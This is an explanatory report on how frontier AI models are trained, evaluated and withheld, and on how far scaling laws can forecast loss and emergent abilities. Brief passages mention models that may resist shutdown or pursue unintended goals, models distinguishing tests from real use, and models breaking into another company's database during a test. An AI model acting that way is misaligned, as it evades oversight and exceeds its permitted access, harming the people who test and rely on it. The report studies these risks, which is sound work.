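# Whether AI developers can foresee dangerous capabilities, and when they withhold a model

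## How a frontier model is built, tested and released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build these models through training, in which software adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. In the process, the model gains a broad set of abilities, from translation to programming. Developers don't program these abilities individually, so they can discover some they never planned. If engineers test a half-trained model and find that it can break into computer networks, could the developer have known this before training began, and what can it still decide?

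*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes how a company could train a model with skills in cyberattack or weapons design without intending to. In his 2024 interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the head of Meta a question close to the one this report addresses, and Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract.

### From data to weights

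A model is a network of simple calculating units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. Training produces these weights. A thief would want them because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

Most of the computing goes into pretraining. The developer gathers text, images and other data, largely from the internet, and has the model predict it piece by piece. The pieces of text, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the same errors less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of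 dollars.

Developers measure the size of such a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, and Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta had trained it on around 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Developers track progress during the training run using the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the true next token had probability *p*, the loss on it is −ln *p*, and developers report the average over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction. Because the average covers recipes and court judgments as well as malware,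 a fall in it does not show which skills have improved.

The developer needs tests for that. During the run it regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview calls them snapshots. The developer can test any checkpoint on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When Zuckerberg spoke to Patel, Meta was still training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights. That model already scored about 85 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The finished 70-billion-weight model, the best Meta had ready to release, scored about 82.

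Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour attempts that earn a reward. The reward may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. The model also gains abilities during post-training. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in pretraining. A forecast that covers only pretraining therefore misses some of the abilities the finished model will have.

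The developer then builds a system around the model, with an interface, filters, and perhaps a web browser or a command line for the model to operate. This system also changes how dangerous the model is. A model that could otherwise only describe an attack could attempt one if it had a terminal and an internet connection.

### Ability, inclination and harm

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they listed nine such abilities, including deception and political strategy. Companies use shorter lists in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to safeguards and decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical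 capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework.

In cyberattack, the dangerous ability is finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent, a model working with tools and little supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. For biology, Patel gave Zuckerberg a hypothetical case in which a user shows a model a Petri dish, and it explains why a smallpox sample did not grow and what to change. A novice could get that help from an experienced colleague but not from a textbook. For automated AI research, Anthropic uses a capability threshold, which is a described level of ability at which a developer commits to act. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it compresses two years of progress into one. All of these skills also have good uses. Software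 owners, for example, want to find flaws before attackers do, so a developer seldom wants simply to train the skill away.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to do harm, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that neither developer nor user supplied. A refusal is evidence only of what a model is inclined to do, because a model that declines to write an attack may still be able to write it. For this reason, Anthropic runs some of its tests on a "helpful only" version without safeguards (measures that lower the risk from an ability, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and access checks).

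A model's inclinations are much harder to establish than its abilities, because one success proves an ability but no number of well-behaved answers proves that a model will behave well everywhere. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that may say it does not object to being shut down. Testers still would not know what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Because inclination is so hard to test, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its aims are bad. Under this cautious rule, even a very well-behaved model counts as dangerous once it is capable enough.

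A model's ability or inclination to do something dangerous can lead to harm, but is not yet harm itself. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that drafts common definitions for regulators, distinguishes actual from potential harm in *Name it to tame it*. An AI incident leads to actual harm, such as injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure, while an AI hazard is an event that could lead to such harm. A model on a company's server that can write working attacks on hospital software is a hazard in the everyday sense. The harm occurs when somebody's attack shuts a hospital down. The developer controls who gets access to the model, but not much of what happens between access and harm, such as how competent the attacker is or how quickly hospitals repair their software.

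### Four moments at which a danger can come to light

Before training a model, a developer can test weaker ones, meaning its earlier models and the small experimental ones that precede a large run, and extrapolate from the results. If the results look bad, Shevlane and colleagues recommend delaying the run, changing the data or methods, or training a smaller model. These steps are fully reversible, and their costs are commercial. They also advise developers to have other work ready for the idle chips and not to promise customers a particular model by a particular date. However, the evidence is weakest at this stage, and extrapolation misses emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack.

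During training, testers can gather direct evidence of a model's capabilities by running the same evaluations on successive checkpoints. The developer can then pause, return to an earlier checkpoint or change the rest of the run. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that taking a model off a public service stops the public from misusing it, but stopping a training run leaves weights that someone may steal. Deleting every copy would end that risk, unless someone had already taken one. METR also warns that a model could act on unintended goals during training, which is more plausible in reinforcement learning, where models run code and use tools.

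After training a model, the developer has some time to study it before release. Outside testers may get access, and the company's own staff start using the model for their work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts this internal period at weeks or months. Staff use can expose problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that appeared only once employees had limited, monitored access to a new model. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and later let staff back in. A developer can easily withdraw access at this stage, but it cannot so easily undo a model's effects on the outside world. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts how models that the public could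 not use broke into another company's database during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has since set out two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it moves from staff use to release.

After release, far more people try far more things with a model. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Shevlane and colleagues use this example to show that a model can have an ability that nobody has noticed. Drawing out such abilities through prompting, tools or further training is called elicitation, and it continues after release.

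How much a developer can undo after release depends mostly on who holds the weights. Under hosted access, the model runs on the developer's own servers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that this lets the developer update or shut down every instance if a problem appears. With open weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it unmonitored.

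A developer cannot fully reverse the release of even a hosted model, because other developers can collect the model's answers and train their own models on them. Those models keep working if the original developer later shuts its model down. Some researchers have used this technique, called distillation, with as few as 1,000 examples.

### Degrees of withholding

Withholding covers any decision to give less access than the developer's usual release. The mildest form is delay, where the developer releases the model later, after more testing or with better safeguards. A safety committee of OpenAI's board can request a delay, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally done so twice, as quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Other delays are planned from the start. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how OpenAI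 released four increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, while studying possible harms with outside partners.

Restricted access, a stronger step, gives the model only to chosen users, often for a stated purpose, as with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The restriction is much easier to enforce when the developer keeps the weights because, as Solaiman observes, people who receive a downloadable model can pass it on. Solaiman mentions Stability AI, which in 2022 offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before the planned publication of the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days.

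A developer can also let everyone use the model while keeping the weights private. This hosted access is ordinary practice for a company that never publishes weights, and counts as withholding only for one that usually does, as Meta did with Llama 3. Hosting lets the developer monitor use, limit its rate and cut off accounts, but outside researchers lose much of their ability to examine the model. Neither hosting nor restricted access is always the stricter measure, because hosting limits what users receive and restricted access limits who can use the model. Many developers combine them.

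When a company restricts a model to internal use, outsiders have no access to it and may not know it exists. Solaiman calls such systems fully closed and gives Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher as examples. This restriction prevents misuse by customers, but leaves the three dangers that METR lists for unreleased models: theft, misuse by employees, and a model acting on unintended goals. It also gives the company a powerful tool that nobody else can use or inspect.

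The strictest step is to halt training, which stops the ability itself from growing. In 2026, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter security standards had been very costly and had delayed its research. It continued smaller training runs, partly to gather the evidence it wanted before starting the large one.

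## Predicting training loss from smaller runs

A developer can learn a good deal about a large training run from small ones, and what it can predict best is the loss at the end of pretraining. The forecast uses a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, model size or data. The simplest version has three constants:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the final loss of a run with training compute C, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. E is above zero because most sentences can continue in several reasonable ways, and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose. More compute can reduce the remaining loss, a·C^(−b). The constant a sets the size of this reducible part, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks. With b = 0.10, ten times the compute always cuts it to about 79% of its previous size.

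To find the constants, the developer fixes a recipe: the network design, the mix of training data, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and the rules for changing the settings as models grow. It then trains a series of small models with this recipe, perhaps using 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations, and measures the loss of each on the same unseen text. Software finds the values of E, a and b whose curve passes closest to the measurements. The developer then puts the planned run's compute into the formula to get a predicted loss.

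In an invented example, the fit gives E = 1.7 and b = 0.10. The largest small run used 10^21 operations and ended with a loss of 2.70, so the removable part is 1.00. The planned run uses 10^24 operations, a thousand times as many. The removable part therefore shrinks to 1000^(−0.10), or about 0.50, and the predicted loss is about 2.20.

If the true exponent is 0.09, the removable part shrinks only to 0.54, and the run ends at about 2.24 rather than the predicted 2.20. The error grows with the distance of the extrapolation, so the same mistake would put the loss only 0.02 above the prediction for a run of 10^22 operations. The error looks larger when converted into compute, because with b = 0.09 the developer would need about 2,150 times the compute of its small run to reach 2.20, not the 1,000 times it had planned for.

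The floor is also hard to estimate, because no run reaches it and the developer must infer it from the bend in the curve. In the same example, a curve with E = 1.5 and b of about 0.087 gives the same losses at 10^18 and 10^21 operations, and differs by only 0.01 halfway between them. A developer with a few noisy small runs could easily fail to tell the two curves apart, yet at 10^24 the alternative predicts a loss of 2.16. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, acknowledges that the company doesn't know the floor for its own main test data.

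### Where the laws came from

Researchers were predicting how models improve with more data as early as the 1990s. The modern laws for language models date from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that pretraining loss falls predictably with scale over many orders of magnitude. They also concluded that a developer with a growing budget should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that weights and data should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that developers had meanwhile trained several large models on too little data.

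Hoffmann and colleagues popularised a formula that separates the two ingredients. For a model with p weights and d tokens of data,

L(p, d) = E + A/p^α + B/d^β

One term shrinks as the model grows and the other as the data grows. For a fixed compute budget, more weights mean fewer tokens. If the developer picks the best split at every budget, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the formula reduces to the simple law with b = αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.20, for example, b is 0.10, and a developer with a hundred times the compute should use ten times the weights and ten times the tokens. A developer that splits its budget badly gets a worse model than it could have trained with the same compute, and the curve from its small runs may not predict the loss of a better-balanced large run.

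The best-known forecast of this kind is OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results from it. The extrapolation was longer than the one in the invented example, but this is a single case that OpenAI chose to publish, and companies have less reason to publish failed forecasts.

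### How small the small runs can be

Cheap runs are valuable because, as Lourie and colleagues note, experiments now cost developers more than the final training run. Earlier surveys had found scaling laws unreliable when researchers fitted them to models with fewer than about 100 million weights. Lourie and colleagues argue that this was mostly due to poor tuning. Developers choose settings for each run, called hyperparameters. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Bad settings raise the loss for reasons unrelated to the model's size.

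They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law, and with 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 they could see a law, but it predicted the larger models' loss poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256. Many other choices, including how they counted the weights, made little difference.

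Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the combinations came within a narrow margin of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find a good combination about 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger. A developer that searched too little would tend to record losses that are too high, especially for its smallest models. The fitted curve would then fall too steeply, and the forecast loss for the large model would be too low.

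The remedy takes little computing power, since a model with 4 million weights trains in under an hour on a single chip. However, Lourie and colleagues are still cautious about the predicted losses, because extrapolation compounds small errors even after thorough tuning. They recommend using small runs mainly to understand how a design behaves as it grows. In their test case, small runs showed that one placement of the normalisation layer, a standard component, works better in larger models. The biggest Llama 3 model has about 1,500 times as many weights as their largest model. Their results support careful small experiments much more strongly than precise forecasts for frontier models.

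### When the recipe changes

A fitted curve applies only to the training recipe used in the runs it was fitted to. Better data, a new architecture or a better training algorithm can produce a lower loss from the same compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, two years of progress is equivalent to an eightfold increase in compute. In the invented example, that would lower the loss at 10^24 operations from 2.20 to about 2.11. A developer that relied on a two-year-old curve would make a larger error than one that got the exponent wrong by 0.01.

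Much of the improvement comes from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data gave the same gain as 12 times the compute, and better recipes the same gain as 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years. The compute needed would then halve every 13 months, which is near the slow end of the range that Ho and colleagues found. Patel and Han had to compare their models on benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text doesn't fairly compare models trained on different data. A developer that changes its data therefore needs new small runs, and may be unable to compare the new losses with the old ones.

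OpenAI's published losses show how far a company's results can depart from an earlier trend. On code from its own codebase, the company reported a log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these figures can lie well below the floor of 1.7 in the invented example. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR plotted OpenAI's figures against release dates and fitted two joined straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

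A fixed recipe with steadily growing compute would give the opposite pattern, with loss falling by less each year. If the developer in the invented example quadrupled its compute every year from 10^21 operations, its loss would fall by 0.13 in the first year, 0.11 in the second and 0.10 in the third. OpenAI must therefore have increased its compute faster than before or improved its recipe, unless the measurements are misleading.

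Some commentators distrust the measurements. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer is the software that cuts text into tokens. If it cuts text into longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. This could hide some progress around 2024, but it doesn't explain a break in 2026. OpenAI also has little unseen code to test on, which makes small differences less certain. Still, thezvi doubts that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement.

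A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and then caught up. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, at a time when OpenAI was short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve its models. A scaling law predicts little progress in loss under those conditions. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI then fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused compute to scale up with. gw treats this as the default hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

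OpenAI gives a similar account, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. This agreement makes the catch-up explanation the most plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about its compute or recipes for outsiders to separate the causes. It also didn't publish its forecasts for these models. An outsider who extended the 2022 to 2025 trend would have been badly wrong about 2026, while OpenAI's staff, who had results from recent small runs on the new recipe, may have been right.

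OpenAI also thinks that AI could bring a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Each advance would make the existing curves obsolete. A developer could still refit the curves before a large run, but to forecast its models a year ahead, it would have to guess which discoveries it would make by then.

### Why post-training needs its own curves

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives figures for four OpenAI models, including capability scores from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks.

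| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o1 and o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Some of these gains come from letting models reason at length before they answer. OpenAI notes that this greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

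A developer therefore has to forecast the two stages separately, and the curve for reinforcement learning has a different shape. The usual measure is the share of problems the model solves, which can't exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, describes it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

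R₀ is the share the model solves before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling it approaches with more training. M is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply it improves. For example, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60% reaches 40% when C equals M.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) to compare recipes for reinforcement learning. Some recipes had higher performance ceilings than others, while many details changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling. For a stable recipe, they could predict the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its earlier part. This forecast extended much less far ahead than OpenAI's extrapolation for GPT-4. The method also works poorly at the start of a run, when curves with low and high ceilings can look alike. It covers only problems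 like those in the training set, so a developer that adds a new kind of task, such as operating a command line, has changed the recipe and needs a new curve.

### From a loss to an ability

Loss tracks the general strength of base models. Lourie and colleagues draw on earlier experiments in which models with the same loss had the same abilities, as long as their pretraining data was the same. If a developer expects a new base model to match the loss of an old one and keeps the data fixed, it can study the old model to learn what the new one will probably be able to do. In a frontier run, however, the developer usually aims for a loss that none of its models has reached, so it has no old model to study.

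OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which training loss. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason productively step by step, and the model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI published its record partly to support common limits on development. It expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. At the recent rate that Cotra and Denain calculated, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months.

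Averaging is one reason for this uncertainty. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that the average loss can follow a smooth curve while performance on individual tasks improves, levels off or gets worse. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the test text come from code that exploits software flaws, and a new model's loss on those tokens falls from 2.0 to 1.0. If nothing else changes, the average falls by 0.01, about a quarter of the error the developer in the invented example made by misjudging its exponent.

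## Predicting abilities from smaller runs

A developer can also extrapolate task scores, rather than average loss, from its small runs. This can work if the scores rise gradually. But if every small model scores zero, the developer can't tell from those results at what scale the scores will start to rise.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues described emergent abilities, which only larger models have, and concluded that nobody could predict them simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Models typically did no better than random guessing until they reached a certain scale, then did much better. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks among these abilities.

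A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They blamed many of the jumps on scoring that gives credit only for a perfect answer, which can make steady improvement look like a sudden rise. When they plotted the same results using measures that give partial credit, they got mostly smooth curves, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts.

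Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, it completes the whole task with probability *p*²⁰.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a task requires 20 correct steps, a model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per step has learned a great deal but still completes the task only about 1% of the time. Between 90% and 99% per step, its success rate on the task rises from 12% to 82%. Small tests make the jump look even sharper because they can miss rare successes. A developer that gave 100 such tasks to a model with 80% accuracy per step would see no successes about 31% of the time.

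If this is the whole explanation, the developer can score each step separately and extrapolate the per-step score instead. However, an average over the steps can mislead when one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on 19 of the steps and 10% of the time on the other. Its average is about 95% per step, which suggests it completes about a third of the tasks, but it actually completes 8%. The overall score will then depend almost entirely on when the model learns the hard step.

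One reply accepts the arithmetic but holds that the jumps can still be dangerous, because the harm may require every step to succeed. An attacker who completes 18 of the 20 steps of a break-in has not broken in. Writing a working exploit also requires a chain of steps, and this ability jumped in Claude Mythos Preview. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under pass-or-fail scoring but improves continuously under a finer measure. A developer can decide on a release without settling that question. If its last model completed 12% of attacks and its new one completes 82%, the new model is far more dangerous, whatever caused the jump.

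A model that completes only some steps of a task can still be dangerous, because a skilled attacker may be able to supply the missing ones. For such a user, the danger rises more gradually than the model's score on the whole task. A developer therefore has reason to record both the per-step score, which gives earlier warning, and the whole-task score, which measures what the model can do alone.

Other researchers dispute that scoring causes all the jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested saved checkpoints on multiple-choice exams. They replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its probabilities for all the answers. Both still improved abruptly once the pretraining loss fell below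 a certain level. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergence by loss rather than size, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). But a developer learns what that level is only after some model has crossed it.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a mathematical counterexample, an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the standard network design for language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. No change of scoring can remove that jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves allowed for some real discontinuities. Their paper left 8% of the sharply jumping datasets in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, as emergent as before, according to Zhao, Qin and colleagues in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025).

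The way tests are scored thus explains many of the known jumps in ability, but not all. When several models in a row score zero, a developer can't tell from those scores whether the models are improving in ways the test doesn't show or still lack something essential.

### How a score loses its link with compute

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later worked with Schoelkopf and others to study why task scores remain so hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examined multiple-choice tests, which are about as simple to score as tests can be. The researchers used twelve benchmarks and five families of models with up to 13 billion weights. For each question, they measured how closely a model's result followed its training compute, and repeated the measurement at each stage of the calculation that turns the model's output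 into a score.

An invented question with four possible answers shows the stages.

| Stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood of the correct answer | −4.61 | −3.22 |
| Probability of the correct answer, out of all possible text | 1% | 4% |
| Probabilities of the three wrong answers | 0.5%, 0.3%, 0.2% | 6%, 1%, 1% |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 50% | 33% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

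The calculation starts from the log likelihood, which is the loss on the correct answer with its sign reversed. The log likelihood is strongly correlated with compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Turning the log likelihood into a probability doesn't change how the models rank, so the link with compute stays the same when measured by rank.

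The correlation first weakened when the calculation discarded all text except the four answer choices and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%. After this step, the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40%. The correlation weakened further in the final step, which scores the model 1 if the correct answer has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The Brier score did better than accuracy, but it couldn't restore the correlation lost in the rescaling. Partial credit is therefore not a complete remedy, though it smooths some of the jumps.

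This happens because the score depends on particular wrong answers. The larger model in the table gives the correct answer four times as much probability as the smaller one does, but it has also learned to favour one wrong answer. To forecast its score, a developer would have to predict the probability of that wrong answer too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of wrong answers also tend to rise with compute, but they can differ by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct answer.

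Using more questions doesn't simply cancel out these errors. Accuracy depends on whether any single wrong answer is given a higher probability than the correct one on the same question, and the average probability of wrong answers doesn't show this. A forecaster could in principle fit a separate curve to each wrong answer on each question, but Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether anyone could extrapolate those curves accurately. Tasks such as writing an exploit have no fixed list of wrong answers to fit curves to.

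### The part played by chance

Training also involves luck, because a number called the random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Researchers who study scaling usually train only one model at each size, so they don't find out what another seed would have produced.

Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result changed suddenly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have seen a jump.

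Chance can badly mislead a forecast based on small models. Suppose four small models of increasing size have a 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% chance of learning some ability, and the planned large model has a 90% chance. There is about a 41% chance that none of the small models learns it. In that case, the developer would most likely see the ability appear suddenly in the large model, even though the chance of learning it had doubled from each small model to the next.

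All-or-nothing scoring didn't create the clusters, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which varies continuously. The clusters also appeared in ordinary language models. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two public models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, randomly reset some of their final layers, and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with questions from the exam benchmark MMLU.

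When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies of the smaller model scored close to zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. Others reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Every copy of the larger model scored around that level or above. The loss on the training text still formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 seeds. Two runs with almost the same loss can therefore differ in whether they have learned a particular skill, though here the skill was mostly the answer format and the models were small.

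Chance can still affect what larger models learn. In an experiment on English grammar, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. Three-layer models got around 70% of the hard cases right. Most six-layer models scored 100% on those cases, but some had learned a simpler rule about word order and scored zero.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism that explains why capabilities emerge. Attention heads, which are components of transformers, determine how much each earlier token influences the prediction of the next. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia, a public family of models with many checkpoints saved during training. They used five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten models trained from different random seeds at each size. One task was to continue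 a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. All ten models learned it at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier in training on average.

Within a single training run, the ability appeared abruptly, at a point that varied with the random seed. At the same point, the attention heads changed which earlier tokens they relied on. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint from just before the jump, and that checkpoint gained most of the ability. It could therefore already do much of the remaining computation and was limited by its attention patterns.

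The researchers then varied how hard it was to find the right pattern. In an artificial task, a model had to work out a hidden rule from rows of coloured cells and apply it to the next row. With 512 cells in a row, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps, although they had learned the same kind of rule with shorter rows. When the researchers steered attention towards the right cells, the model learned at once. If large models behave the same way, an ability they have with short inputs may appear much later, and just as suddenly, with long ones.

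All these models had fewer than a billion weights, and the abilities were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills. In most of the experiments, larger models were more likely to succeed, so luck probably matters little for abilities that a frontier model is easily large enough to learn. It could matter more for abilities that the model is only just large enough to learn, which are often the ones a safety team most wants to forecast. A developer can't easily measure the odds of a model learning such an ability, because it can rarely afford to train the same frontier model twice.

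### Forecasting a score

Despite these obstacles, some forecasts have succeeded. Alongside its forecast of GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted the model's results on part of HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the formula as

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

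The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a given problem, C is the training compute, and α and k are constants that OpenAI fitted to the smaller models. The logarithm makes early progress visible, because an increase in the pass rate from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. The forecast covered the average over many problems, and OpenAI noted that performance on a single problem may occasionally get worse with scale.

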